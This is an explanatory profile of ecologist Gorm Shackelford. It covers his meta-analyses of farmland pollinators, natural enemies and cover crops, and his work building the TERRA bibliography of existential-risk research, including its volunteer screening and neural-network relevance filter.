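# Gorm Shackelford: from evidence about farming and conservation to a bibliography of existential risk

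## Ecology at Leeds and evidence synthesis in Cambridge, to 2017

Gorm Shackelford is an ecologist who works on evidence synthesis, which means finding, judging and combining the results of many studies to inform decisions. His early research was on farmland, particularly the insects that pollinate crops and the predators that attack crop pests. Outside ecology, he is probably best known for The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography of research on human extinction and global catastrophe. According to an undated profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, he developed TERRA there. The same profile gives his background as biodiversity, conservation and ecosystem services, fields in which he learned to review large literatures.

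### Reviewing a literature by fixed rules

An ordinary literature review depends heavily on what the reviewer happens to have read. According to *Informing conservation decisions through evidence synthesis and communication*, many such reviews follow no standard method, do not report the method they used, and ignore bias in the studies and in the reviewer's choice of them.

In a systematic review, researchers try to find all the evidence on a question, using a stated search and stated rules for what to include. They screen the titles and abstracts of the publications they find against the rules, then check the full texts of those that pass. Readers who doubt the answer can repeat the search or dispute the rules.

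If the included studies report numbers, the reviewers can go on to a meta-analysis, a statistical method that combines the measured effects into an average effect with its uncertainty. A small or noisy trial should count for less in that average than a large and consistent one. Shackelford, Kelsey and Dicks (2019), in *Effects of cover crops on multiple ecosystem services*, handled this with a standard formula. They divided the mean in the treated plots, $X_E$, by the mean in the control plots, $X_C$, and took the natural logarithm of that ratio, $L$. Its variance is

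$$v = \frac{SD_E^2}{n_E X_E^2} + \frac{SD_C^2}{n_C X_C^2}$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of plots. In the simplest version, each trial gets the weight $1/v$.

This example uses two invented trials of a crop's effect on soil organic matter, with a standard deviation of 2 in every set of plots. Trial A has four plots with the crop, averaging 12 units, and four without, averaging 10. Trial B has sixteen of each, and both sets average 10. For trial A, $L$ is 0.182 and the variance is 0.0169, so the weight is 59. For trial B, $L$ is 0 and the variance is 0.005, so the weight is 200. The weighted average is (59 × 0.182 + 200 × 0) / 259 = 0.042, or 4% more organic matter. A plain average of the two logarithms would have given 10%. The 95% interval runs from 8% less to 18% more, so these two trials do not establish an effect.

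That arithmetic assumes both trials estimate the same true effect, which is rarely plausible in farming. Shackelford used random-effects models, which add to each trial's variance an estimate of how much the true effects differ between trials. If that estimate were 0.02, the weights would become 27 and 40, and the average would rise to 8%.

Shackelford, Kelsey, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Synthesis as the Basis for Decision Analysis*, estimated that an average systematic review in the environmental sciences takes about one person-year and costs £50,000 to £100,000, often for one practice and one outcome. Subject-wide evidence synthesis is a way to reduce that time and expense. Reviewers assess the evidence on all the actions in a subject, such as bird conservation, at once, so they need to read a paper covering five actions only once.

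### The Leeds doctorate

Shackelford began his doctoral research at the University of Leeds in 2010, and his thesis is dated September 2014. Steven Sait supervised him. In the acknowledgments, Shackelford also singles out Tim Benton and Mary Gikungu among his supervisors in Britain and Kenya. He names no earlier degree in the front matter, so the thesis doesn't show where he trained before Leeds.

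The money came from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, Africa College at Leeds, and a programme called Ecosystem Services for Poverty Alleviation. In *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*, Shackelford (2014) recalls that the research council's support confused him, because it typically pays for biomedicine, until he learned that it also funds work on food security. So he started by looking for connections between conservation and food production.

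His thesis connects farming and conservation through two groups of animals, pollinators and the "natural enemies" of pests. Animals pollinate about two thirds of crop species, and pests destroy about a third of crop production. Bees do much of the pollinating, and spiders, predatory beetles and parasitic wasps kill some of the pests. Both groups find food and shelter in hedges, woodland and other uncropped land. If the same habitat supports both, conserving it might raise yields enough to offset some of the cost. The thesis asks whether farmers could manage habitat for both groups together, whether a warmer climate would interfere with this, and where in the world the conflict between farming and nature most needs attention.

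Shackelford studied these questions in four ways. A meta-analysis compared how pollinators and natural enemies respond to habitat. A mapping study used geographic data and spatial scan statistics, which search a map for clusters of unusually high values, to locate hotspots of conflict between agriculture and nature. Some of the strongest were in East Africa. One tentative hotspot included the Taita Hills of south-east Kenya, a patchwork of smallholdings between two national parks, where elephants raid crops and lions kill livestock.

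Shackelford revised the mapping chapter twice in response to criticism. Benton suggested that the maps could also identify hotspots for agricultural intensification, and Shackelford redid the analysis to include them. An anonymous peer reviewer then objected that marking hotspots implied that intensification could not or should not be stopped. Shackelford rewrote the manuscript again, replacing the hotspots with "coldspots" of conservation conflict. The choice of label was partly political, as the data could evidently support either one.

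The fieldwork took place in the Taita Hills, where Shackelford worked with his field assistant Francis Namisiko and a fellow doctoral student, Peter Steward. They set out trap nests, artificial cavities in which some solitary bees and wasps will breed, along a gradient of elevation, used as a proxy for climate, and a gradient of woody vegetation. Shackelford concentrated on a leaf-cutting bee, which pollinates, and a wasp that hunts caterpillars. The two species seemed to respond to temperature in opposite directions along the elevation gradient. Because other conditions also change with elevation, he incubated larvae from the nests in the laboratory at a range of temperatures. The two species did respond differently to heat, which he judged to support the temperature explanation for their distributions without proving it.

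Shackelford concluded that habitat management might conserve communities of pollinators and natural enemies in general, but might fail to conserve a particular bee and a particular wasp together, because warming could favour one and harm the other. He also argued that sub-Saharan Africa should be the priority for resolving conflicts between farming and nature.

### The 2013 meta-analysis of pollinators and natural enemies

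The meta-analysis appeared in *Biological Reviews* in 2013, a year before the thesis, with Steward, Benton, Sait and three others as co-authors. Shackelford designed it, analysed the data and wrote it. His search in July 2011 returned 350 studies published from 2001 to 2010, of which 141 looked relevant by title or abstract. Of those, 46 met the criteria for inclusion and yielded 88 measured effects.

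Each effect was a relation between the complexity of the farmland and the abundance (number of individuals) or richness (number of species) of the animals that researchers counted in the crop. Complexity could be local, meaning how near or how diverse the field margins were, or it could be a feature of the wider landscape, such as the share of uncropped land around the field. To put these measurements on one scale, Shackelford converted each to a correlation $r$ and then to $Z_r = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which nearly equals $r$ for weak correlations.

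| Animals | Studies | Effects | Average $Z_r$ (95% interval) | Does the result survive other assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 19 | 29 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.47) | Yes, in all four checks |
| Spiders | 13 | 27 | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.42) | In three of four |
| Predatory beetles | 14 | 19 | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.32) | Inconclusive |
| Parasitic wasps | 10 | 13 | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.28) | Inconclusive |

The last column matters because many ecologists had described a result only as "non-significant", without giving a number. Shackelford entered these as zero effects, then reran the analysis four times with other guesses about their size and direction. Beetles and wasps showed a clear benefit only when he assumed the unreported effects were all positive.

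Complexity also increased the number of species more than the number of individuals, a difference due mainly to spiders. Shackelford interpreted this to mean that complex farmland may make pollination and pest control more stable without increasing them much.

Natural enemies as a group also benefited (0.19), and the difference between them and the pollinators was not statistically significant. Shackelford still did not conclude that one kind of habitat suits them all, and I think that caution was right given what the 46 studies had measured.

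Hardly anyone had yet sampled both groups in the same fields, so he was comparing bees on one set of farms with spiders on another. The studies also had not measured pollination or pest control directly. Having more predators does not necessarily mean having fewer pests, because some predators eat each other, and an inefficient pollinator could in theory crowd out an efficient one. The two groups also do not always prefer the same plants. In one experiment he cites, the flower most attractive to hoverflies was the least attractive to bees. In studies of the wider landscape, bees responded significantly more strongly than beetles. Of the 46 studies, 34 came from Europe or North America and only one came from Africa. His Kenyan fieldwork was an attempt to fill part of that gap, and there he found a bee and a wasp with opposite responses.

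### Cambridge and Conservation Evidence

Shackelford moved from Leeds to the Department of Zoology at Cambridge between the end of his doctorate in 2014 and 2017, most likely by 2016. Neither his thesis nor his later papers give a start date, but a 2016 grant from The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, supported him and paid for the project described below. The university published the project's main product in 2017.

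William Sutherland, the department's professor of conservation biology, founded Conservation Evidence, a project that summarises studies of whether conservation actions work. His guiding question, according to the episode *Bill Sutherland* of the podcast Saving Wildlife with Sam, is why conservationists can't look up the evidence for an action before taking it, as doctors can for a treatment before prescribing it.

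Shackelford contributed a synopsis on farmland and rangeland in California and other places with a Mediterranean climate, which he wrote with Rodd Kelsey of The Nature Conservancy, Lynn Dicks and two others. *The Promise and Challenges of Diversified Farm Management For Multiple Ecosystem Services*, by Kelsey, Shackelford and colleagues, put California's agriculture at about ten million acres, $45 billion and more than 400 crops. The synopsis covers 20 practices and seven ecosystem services in 762 paragraphs, each describing one study's test of one practice on one service. Conservation Evidence's *Crop production* entry on cover crops, for example, includes a paragraph on a trial in the Salinas Valley in 1986–1988, in which lettuce yields were similar across six plots for each of two cover crops and six bare plots.

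A group of 23 academics, consultants and charity staff then scored the summaries from 0 to 100 for benefits, harms and certainty, with about ten people scoring each combination of practice and service. They used the Delphi method, scoring anonymously and in rounds. After the first round they saw the group's median scores and one another's comments, and if a third or more disagreed with a verdict, they scored it again. A practice counted as "beneficial" if its median scores were above 60 for benefits, below 20 for harms and above 60 for certainty. If its median score for certainty was below 40, its effectiveness was "unknown", as it was for 49 of the 91 combinations they assessed.

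### Ten meta-analyses of cover crops

The experts judged cover crops "likely to be ineffective or harmful" for yield. Farmers grow these crops, often over winter, instead of leaving the soil bare. Governments in Europe and the United States were paying for them, and in the 2019 cover-crop paper Shackelford and colleagues examined in more detail what the public was getting in return. They ran a separate meta-analysis for each of ten outcomes, using 326 experiments from 57 publications, nearly all from Italy, California and Spain.

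| Outcome | Publications | Plots with cover crops, compared with plots without |
|---|---|---|
| Food crop yield | 38 | No significant difference |
| Soil organic matter | 12 | 9% more |
| Soil microbial biomass | 7 | 41% more |
| Soil nitrogen | 25 | 22% less, but inconclusive |
| Soil water in spring | 11 | 13% less |
| Nitrate leaching | 6 | Inconclusive |
| Carbon dioxide from soil | 7 | 15% more |
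| Weed abundance | 13 | 27% less |
| Weed diversity | 3 | No significant difference |
| Damage to food crops | 4 | No significant difference |

The first row combines two opposite effects, so it is of little use to a farmer choosing which cover crop to plant. Food crops yielded 16% more after legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, than on bare plots. They yielded 7% less after other cover crops, though those cover crops also cut nitrate leaching by 53%.

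Other farm practices may also have masked some effects. Cover crops dried the soil without lowering yields, even in a dry climate, but only two of the 38 publications on yield reported crops without irrigation. A farmer who relies on rain might well see a loss. The authors also warn against reading the carbon dioxide figure as proof that cover crops harm the climate, since the soil was storing more organic matter too.

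The authors had to assume a P-value for 78% of the comparisons because the original publications gave no exact one, but changing the assumptions undermined only the two nitrogen results. They found too few studies to draw conclusions about pollination, natural enemies or other wildlife, the subjects of Shackelford's doctorate. They also wanted readers to be able to select the experiments relevant to their own farms and recalculate the averages, an idea Shackelford later pursued in a website called Metadataset.

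### From evidence to a ranking of practices

No practice in the synopsis was good for all seven services, so land managers still have to choose between practices. *Evidence Synthesis as the Basis for Decision Analysis* turned the experts' scores into a ranking. Compost's effect on crop production scored 50 for benefits, 10 for harms and 75 for certainty. Shackelford, Kelsey, Sutherland and colleagues divided the benefits score by the highest benefits score in the assessment (50/90 = 0.56) and reversed the harms score so that less harm scored higher (90/100 = 0.90). They averaged the two to get 0.73, multiplied by the certainty to get 0.55, and divided by the best result for crop production, 0.75, to get a final score of 0.73. They repeated this for each service, added a score for cost, multiplied each score by how much the user cares about it, and added up the results.

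With equal weights, cover crops came first and compost second, with 96% of the cover crops' total. Compost came first for an imaginary user who cared only about crops and soil, and also for one who cared only about biodiversity and climate. Three staff of The Nature Conservancy then tried the web version for land in California's Santa Clara Valley, using seven sets of weights. Cover crops came first or second with every set.

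One weakness of the ranking is that it favours widely studied practices, because a practice scores zero by default on any criterion without good evidence. Cover crops came first partly for this reason. They had scores on six criteria, with an average of 0.79, while second-placed compost had scores on only five but averaged 0.91. Filling the gaps with a neutral 0.5 instead moved compost into first place and planting flowers, which had been well down the list, into the top five.

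They themselves noticed another odd result, that compost scored as well for biodiversity as restoring habitat along rivers. The studies behind compost's score were biased towards plants of no conservation concern. Because the scores and summaries were open, they could set compost's biodiversity benefit to zero and rerun the ranking. Compost still came first for the user who cared about biodiversity and climate.

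The synopsis, the scoring and the web tool together cost about £125,000 and took two person-years, with the experts working unpaid. At the prices the authors quote, 20 separate systematic reviews would have cost £1 million to £2 million. They concede that their rapid reviews were less robust than systematic reviews, and suggest keeping systematic reviews for practices where the evidence is complicated, controversial or inconclusive.

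## The move to CSER and the building of TERRA, 2017 to 2018

By the autumn of 2017 Shackelford was working on existential risk as well as farm practices. In a notice published on 25 October, *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017), CSER named him as the research associate leading TERRA and asked volunteers to help classify 8,590 papers.

CSER studies how humanity could die out or civilisation collapse, and how to make either less likely. According to CSER's *About us*, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. Its research covers biological and environmental risks as well as artificial intelligence (AI).

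Shackelford does not seem to have published an account of how or why he moved to CSER, and his profile there gives no date for the move. He continued to work with earlier colleagues. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020), the paper on TERRA, lists him at CSER, the Department of Zoology and BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. William Sutherland, the founder of Conservation Evidence, had the same three affiliations and was the paper's last author, a position that often goes to a senior colleague.

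*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* acknowledges a grant from Templeton World Charity Foundation that made TERRA possible, but does not specify which one. It was probably the grant for CSER's flagship project on extreme technological risks, because CSER lists the paper among that project's related resources. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* puts that grant at $2,744,668, from October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director. The grant paid for a whole research programme, so its size does not show what TERRA cost. The David and Claudia Harding Foundation supported several of the paper's authors, and the university repository's record of the paper also lists the Casey & Family Foundation and Matthew Wage as sponsors.

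### Too much research to read

In any large field, researchers publish faster than reviewers can find and combine the results. The TERRA paper describes this problem as especially bad for existential risk, which had only recently become a field of its own, although work in AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy was already relevant to it. The authors also counted as evidence any information, including philosophical arguments, that could support a decision, so they could not limit the search to experiments or measurements.

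They proposed two ways to reduce the work. The first was to share the screening among many people, as Cochrane, which sets the standard for systematic reviews in medicine, already did. In a test they cite, this cut the cost of screening by 88%. The second was to have a computer predict which publications were relevant. Earlier research suggested that this could save 30–70% of the human work.

Several bibliographies of existential risk already existed. Shackelford and colleagues found them useful but objected that they lacked the transparent searches and clearly stated inclusion rules of a systematic review.

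That criticism is a little unfair to the best of them, the Global Challenges Bibliography, an appendix to Pamlin and Armstrong's *Global Challenges* (2015). Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compiled the original version in 2011, with 115 entries, and the 2015 version had 178. The appendix lists eight search phrases and the main databases. But the compilers started with publications they already knew, followed up the reference lists, and chose what to include mainly by whether it was of "general interest". Another team could have repeated the keyword searches but would probably have ended up with a different list.

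The compilers had left out most research on particular risks because they considered it "far too voluminous to catalogue". TERRA initially had the same restriction, though CSER planned to run a separate search for each risk later. CSER also conceded that a catalogue too long for people to read would be of limited use.

### Searching for publications on human extinction

TERRA defines a risk as catastrophic if it causes about 10 million or more deaths, and existential if it causes human extinction or the collapse of human civilisation. Ten million people were about one in 750 of the world's population in 2017, so the bibliography covers a wide range of harm. Its creators set no threshold for the collapse of civilisation, so volunteers had to judge that for themselves.

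The search began with the keywords from the Global Challenges Bibliography, such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". In 2017 the team ran them in Scopus, a database of mainly academic journal articles, and compared the results with the bibliography's entries. Whenever an entry was in Scopus but not in the results, they looked for a keyword that would have found it. They added the keyword unless it was too general, then ran the search again.

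One entry, Dennis Dieks's 1992 article "Doomsday – Or: The dangers of statistics", has none of the original phrases in its title, but a search for "doomsday" finds it. The final list has 29 terms for titles, abstracts and keywords, including "doom", "end of the world" and "historical collapse".

This check can only reveal gaps in the search that affect publications Baum and his colleagues had already found. They had warned that research communities used different vocabularies. Researchers on AI and other emerging technologies often wrote of "existential risk", for instance, but researchers on environmental risks rarely did. The TERRA team partly compensated by searching reference lists for eight of the terms. This can find a paper that uses quite different wording but cites something with, for example, "human extinction" in the title.

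Shackelford and colleagues chose Scopus because they wanted the search to run automatically every month, and it was the only database that gave their software direct access. But Scopus covered books poorly and did not include Rees's own *Our Final Century*, so they advised readers to use TERRA alongside other bibliographies.

### Deciding what was relevant

A search for words like "doom" and "catastrophic risk" returns many publications about novels, theology and insurance. Under the inclusion rules, volunteers were to reject publications about artistic, fictional or religious works, and to accept one about insurance only if it concerned a global catastrophe and loss of life, not just financial loss.

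The main rule was that a publication had to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. This included papers on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not papers on the geological evidence of a past impact. Papers on climate change qualified only if they considered it on a globally catastrophic scale, and papers on disaster management only if the disaster was global. Volunteers could also accept philosophical work, such as a discussion of the value of the future lives that preventing extinction would save.

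TERRA collects only research that discusses catastrophe directly, so it leaves out much of the relevant research. For example, it leaves out geologists' records of past impacts, which are part of the evidence for how often large asteroids strike. Without some such limit, volunteers would have had to consider large parts of geology, medicine and climate science.

They also tagged each relevant publication with the risks it discussed. One broad search could then serve narrower questions, as in subject-wide evidence synthesis, and someone interested only in pandemics would not have to search again. CSER divided the risks into fifteen categories and used ten of them as tags.

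| Group | Used as tags | Not used as tags |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological collapse | Climate change; ecosystem failure | Toxic pollution |
| Societal collapse | War or terrorism | Behaviour change, such as people deciding not to reproduce; totalitarianism |
| Technological collapse | Artificial intelligence; biotechnology; other science or technology; system failure, such as the loss of the electricity grid | None |
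| Risks that people do not cause | Biological disaster; cosmic disaster; geological disaster | Alien intelligence; the shutdown of a simulated universe |

The categories are based on the cause of a catastrophe, not on how people would die. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, belongs under war or terrorism even though the victims would starve. A natural pandemic is a biological disaster, but genetic engineering belongs under biotechnology and biological weapons under war or terrorism.

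Papers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) belong under artificial intelligence. Papers on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, could also go under war or terrorism. Papers on accidents with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, belong under other science or technology and possibly also under climate change.

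Shackelford and colleagues also pointed to an alternative scheme that Shahar Avin, one of their co-authors, had published with others in 2018. It groups risks by the systems they would damage, such as food or security, and by how the harm would spread. This grouping may be more useful for planning, since one precaution can protect against several causes, but sorting abstracts by cause is probably easier because authors usually name the cause.

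### The volunteers and the authors

Anyone could take part. The team advertised on Facebook, Twitter and CSER's website, and at a workshop during the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. The conference took place at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, according to CSER's *CCCR 2018*. Catherine Rhodes wrote in CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that one of its four themes was the challenges of evidence.

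The TERRA website showed each volunteer titles and abstracts in random order, which reduced bias in what people chose to assess. It also let people estimate how the field was changing before every paper had been assessed, which they couldn't have done if volunteers had worked from the oldest papers to the newest. Volunteers were asked to skip a publication if they were unsure of its relevance, and to lean towards including it if they were torn.

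Anyone who had assessed at least 500 publications by 31 August 2018 was invited to be a co-author. At a minute each, 500 assessments would take just over eight hours, which is not much work for authorship of a journal article. The invitation depended on how many publications people assessed, not how carefully they did it, so the main protection against careless work was to have several people assess the same publication.

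Nineteen people reached the threshold, but the paper has 24 authors, so at least five did not qualify this way. The paper has no list of who did what, but it includes the first eight authors, all at CSER, among the 19. They were Shackelford, Luke Kemp, Rhodes, Lalitha Sundaram, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, SJ Beard, Haydn Belfield and Julius Weitzdörfer. Sutherland's contribution is unclear.

Most of these colleagues were not specialists in reviewing evidence. The 2019 *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* gives examples of their usual work. Kemp, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised a United Nations panel on the governance of AI. Rhodes was meeting groups in Washington that worked on catastrophic biological risks, and Sundaram was helping South African groups to develop cheap tests for viruses. Beard was writing about the ethics of population, and Weitzdörfer had co-edited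 a book on extreme events.

The authors from outside CSER came from Oxford's earth sciences department, the think tank Demos, a Norwegian security company and St Andrews Botanic Garden, among other places. One of them, David Denkenberger, worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and had studied alternative foods for catastrophes that destroy crops.

### How the neural network predicted relevance

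Once volunteers had labelled enough publications, Shackelford and colleagues used the labels to train a neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights until its predictions fit the examples. They left out publications without abstracts and randomly assigned 80% of the rest to training and 20% to testing. They needed the test set because a network can memorise its training examples and then fail on new abstracts.

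The network took the first 200 words of each abstract as input. The average abstract was that long, so many of the longer ones lost their final sentences, where authors often put their conclusions. The network converted each word into a list of numbers called a word embedding. Training tends to give similar numbers to words that have similar effects on the prediction. If "asteroid" and "comet" get similar numbers, examples about asteroids also improve the predictions for papers about comets.

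The paper attributes the embeddings to a "convolution" layer. In a standard design, an embedding layer produces the numbers, and a separate convolution layer combines those of a few neighbouring words at a time, so that a phrase such as "nuclear winter" can count for more than its two words separately. The paper does not give the number of layers or their sizes, so nobody could rebuild the network exactly from the description.

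The results then passed to a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The authors do not print an equation, but a network of this type usually ends with a weighted sum, which it converts into a probability:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j h_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here the $h_j$ are the numbers that reach the final step, the $w_j$ and $b$ are weights set during training, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the publication is relevant. For example, if $z$ is −1 for an abstract, $p$ is 0.27.

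At 0.27, the paper would be included with a threshold of 0.2 but not with one of 0.5. The team set three thresholds, intended to find about 50%, 75% and 95% of the relevant publications, and let users choose among them. A lower threshold misses fewer relevant papers but leaves users with more irrelevant ones to read.

### Why people had the final say

From November 2017, participants received a monthly email of new publications that the network had predicted to be relevant. A publication entered the main bibliography only after at least one person had assessed it. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* explains that the algorithm is not perfect and that the human check is quality control. Because the network works from word patterns, it can easily select papers that mention human survival only in passing, which the inclusion rules were meant to exclude.

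People reviewing the email could remove an irrelevant paper, but they would not see a relevant one that the network had rejected. The rejected paper stayed in the database, where a volunteer might still find it on the website. CSER openly accepted this limitation, because the system saved time by sparing reviewers from reading the rejected papers.

CSER also explained why researchers should not simply use a search engine. Search engines keep their algorithms secret and may give different results to different people, and each user has to sort through the results alone. TERRA's keywords and rules were public, and researchers could use each other's screening. The argument is stronger for the keywords and shared screening than for the neural network, because it would be hard to work out why the network rejected a particular abstract.

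## What TERRA found and what became of it, 2018 to 2026

By 31 August 2018, TERRA's database held 12,635 publications. In ten months, 51 volunteers had screened 10,001 of them, and 2,313 had been marked as relevant by at least one volunteer. Shackelford and colleagues reported these results in the journal *Futures* in December 2019. They also checked how often the volunteers agreed and how well the neural network predicted their decisions.

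### How far the volunteers agreed

Two or more people had screened 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more.

The authors scored agreement on each publication from the share of its assessors who voted "relevant". A publication scored 100% if all or none of them did, and 50% if they split evenly. Average agreement was 87% over all 5,961 publications but only 56% over the 1,722 that at least one assessor considered relevant. The other 4,239 each scored 100%, which raised the overall average: (1,722 × 56% + 4,239 × 100%) / 5,961 = 87%.

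The 56% is the better guide to how well the inclusion rules worked, because volunteers who rejected every publication would also have agreed perfectly. When one person marked a publication as relevant, typically about one other marked it as irrelevant. Shackelford and colleagues attribute this to a new and wide-ranging field with blurry boundaries, and to volunteers with different disciplines and worldviews. They do not explain how they scored a publication that only one of three people marked as relevant. If they counted it as 67%, because two of the three agreed, no publication could score below 50%, and an average of 56% would be close to the worst possible result.

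A publication still needed only one vote to enter the downloadable bibliography. The team ranked the entries by the number of "relevant" votes minus the number of "irrelevant" ones, so publications that many people had seen could rank highest. These were often recent, because the monthly emails directed people to new work. The team recommended using the ranking only as a starting point.

Agreement also varied with the type of risk. It was highest for publications about biotechnology, at 74%, and significantly above average for artificial intelligence, climate change, biological disasters and cosmic disasters. For the other five tags, including ecosystem failure and war or terrorism, it did not differ significantly from the average. The authors thought some risks might define the field more than others, and warned against marginalising the less distinctive ones. They also thought the distinctive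 risks might simply be bigger, or that their volunteers, who were not a random sample, might not represent the field.

Some of the pattern may come from the tagging method. Only one volunteer had to apply a tag, so a publication that several people considered relevant had more chances to be tagged. But that would raise agreement for every tag, so it does not readily explain why biotechnology scored higher than war.

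The warning about marginalised risks still seems apt. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues grouped publications by shared references and found ten clusters, including artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics. Nuclear war was not a separate cluster, although researchers have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change.

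### More reading for each relevant paper

TERRA's authors concluded from its results that the literature on existential risk was large and growing fast, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom had once suggested that there were fewer publications on human extinction than on dung beetles. The curve they fitted to the search results rises from about 160 publications for 1997 to about 625 for 2017. They call this growth exponential, but the curve is quadratic, so the yearly increase keeps getting larger while the percentage growth slows.

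Relevant publications increased too, but more slowly than the total, so reviewers had to read more abstracts to find each one. Shackelford and his coauthors found this more worrying than the growth in the total. They were also surprised by a rapid rise in publications after 2000 and a rapid fall after 2010, which they did not explain.

### What the neural network saved and what it missed

The authors judged the network by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the publications a model marks as relevant that really are relevant. Recall is the share of the really relevant publications that the model finds. In symbols,

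$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of relevant publications that the model flags, $FP$ the number of irrelevant ones it flags, and $FN$ the number of relevant ones it misses. A model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, but it would save nobody any work.

The team retrained the network on 28 August 2018, when 2,758 of the publications were still unscreened. They estimated precision and recall from the test set, then multiplied precision by the number of unscreened publications each model flagged to estimate how many of those were relevant. The last column below divides that estimate by recall to estimate the number of relevant publications among all those unscreened.

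| Model | Recall | Precision | Flagged, of 2,758 | Estimated relevant among those flagged | Implied relevant in the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 | 318 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 | 309 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 | 244 |

A reviewer using the high-recall model would read 46% of the abstracts, about four for every relevant one, and would miss about 13 relevant papers. With the medium-recall model, the reviewer would read 25% and miss about 76. With the low-recall model, the reviewer would read 9%, and half of those abstracts would be relevant, but the reviewer would miss half of the relevant papers.

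If screening each abstract takes a minute, the high-recall model would save 25 hours on this set. The authors point out that people can reject many irrelevant papers very quickly, so the real saving is probably smaller.

All three models worked on the same set of publications, so the estimates in the last column should be equal. They range from 244 to 318, which shows how rough they are. Shackelford and colleagues also estimated 303 by assuming that 11% of the set was relevant, the proportion of double-screened publications with at least two votes for relevance. They noted that this was close to the high-recall model's 305. However, the bibliography requires only one vote. By that standard, 23% of the screened publications were relevant, and the same set would contain about 640 relevant publications.

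The test set was also fairly small. The recall figures, reported to four decimal places, fit a set with 146 relevant publications, of which the models found 140, 110 and 73. If 146 is correct (a multiple of it would also fit), the true recall of the high-recall model could plausibly be between 91% and 98%.

The authors were pleased that the network recognised several recent papers they already knew to be relevant, though they admitted this was only anecdotal. The two examples they cite are by their own co-authors Shahar Avin and David Denkenberger. Overall, they thought the network worked well for recommending papers by email and might replace manual screening in reviews where missing some papers is acceptable, particularly rapid reviews.

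They were less optimistic about the network's long-term value. If enough people share the screening over enough years, they can read every paper, and a network that misses some will then help little unless its precision and recall both improve.

### Cancer cells in a bibliography of catastrophe

Besides the gaps in Scopus, the authors listed other limits for reviewers to consider before relying on TERRA. Nobody had screened 21% of the publications, and only one person had screened many of the others. The volunteers' expertise also varied, but the authors thought this was unlikely to exclude relevant papers, partly because volunteers were told to include a paper when unsure.

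That instruction favors recall over precision, and too many irrelevant papers got in. In later, undated guidance on TERRA, CSER reported that volunteers could be too permissive, especially at first, because they did not want to exclude a paper that someone else might consider relevant. CSER clarified the rules and removed some false positives by hand.

*Concept Mapping for CSER’s “TERRA” Project* (Haselwimmer, 2020), a study of the bibliography's contents, had found examples. It maps each publication as a dot, and publications with similar abstracts tend to lie close together. Stefan Haselwimmer's software counted the phrases in each abstract to give it a position in a space with one dimension per phrase, then flattened that space to two dimensions. The software processed Wikipedia articles on topics such as "nuclear winter" in the same way to provide labels for the maps.

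One large cluster contained 1,050 papers on cell biology, medicine and cancer. A few had one reviewer's vote for relevance, but none had two. Haselwimmer connected the cluster to one of TERRA's search phrases, "survival of human", which can find papers on the survival of human civilisation but also medical papers on the survival of human cells. Haselwimmer proposed excluding any paper that contained the phrase together with "cells", "cancer", "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) or "in vitro". The filter caught 494 papers, none of which reviewers had accepted.

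The team was already using the same search phrase in 2018, so many of the unanimous rejections behind the 87% agreement were probably cancer papers too. Rejecting them probably also accounted for some of the work the network saved, and a filter with five search terms could have rejected some of them.

The maps are only a rough guide. Flattening a space with many dimensions can place unrelated papers close together, as Haselwimmer warned. Most of the papers around the "Pandemic" label were about disasters in cities, and some papers near "Societal collapse" were about collapsing structures.

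Haselwimmer also suggested ways to keep volunteers interested. Beginners could reject the obvious cases while experienced reviewers handled the difficult ones, and volunteers could "colour in" one part of the map at a time instead of working through an apparently endless list.

### The updates and later uses

From mid-2019, CSER posted a selection of the network's monthly finds on its website. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 17 of these posts, which contain 2 to 21 publications each and 128 in all. For example, the first entry in CSER's *6 Recent Publications on Existential Risk (Dec 2020 update)* (2021) is a philosophy article about restricting science under uncertainty. CSER said that including a paper did not mean endorsing it.

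The last post on the list is for January 2021. CSER announced the list in May 2023 under a title that ends in 2021, which suggests that the public series had stopped. But on TERRA's home page, CSER offers updates from June 2019 "to today". In 2024 SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted the *Futures* paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, and according to the note introducing Shackelford and colleagues, CSER was still maintaining and updating TERRA. Subscribers may therefore still receive the monthly emails, but there is no sign of a public update after January 2021.

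The bibliography grew after the *Futures* paper. CSER's *All publications* runs to at least 288 pages of ten entries, or about 2,880 publications, compared with the 2,313 that had a vote for relevance in August 2018. The newest entries on page 288 date from 2021. The page also lists articles on educational leadership and on statistical tests for extreme outliers, so the bibliography still seems to include work with little relevance to existential risk.

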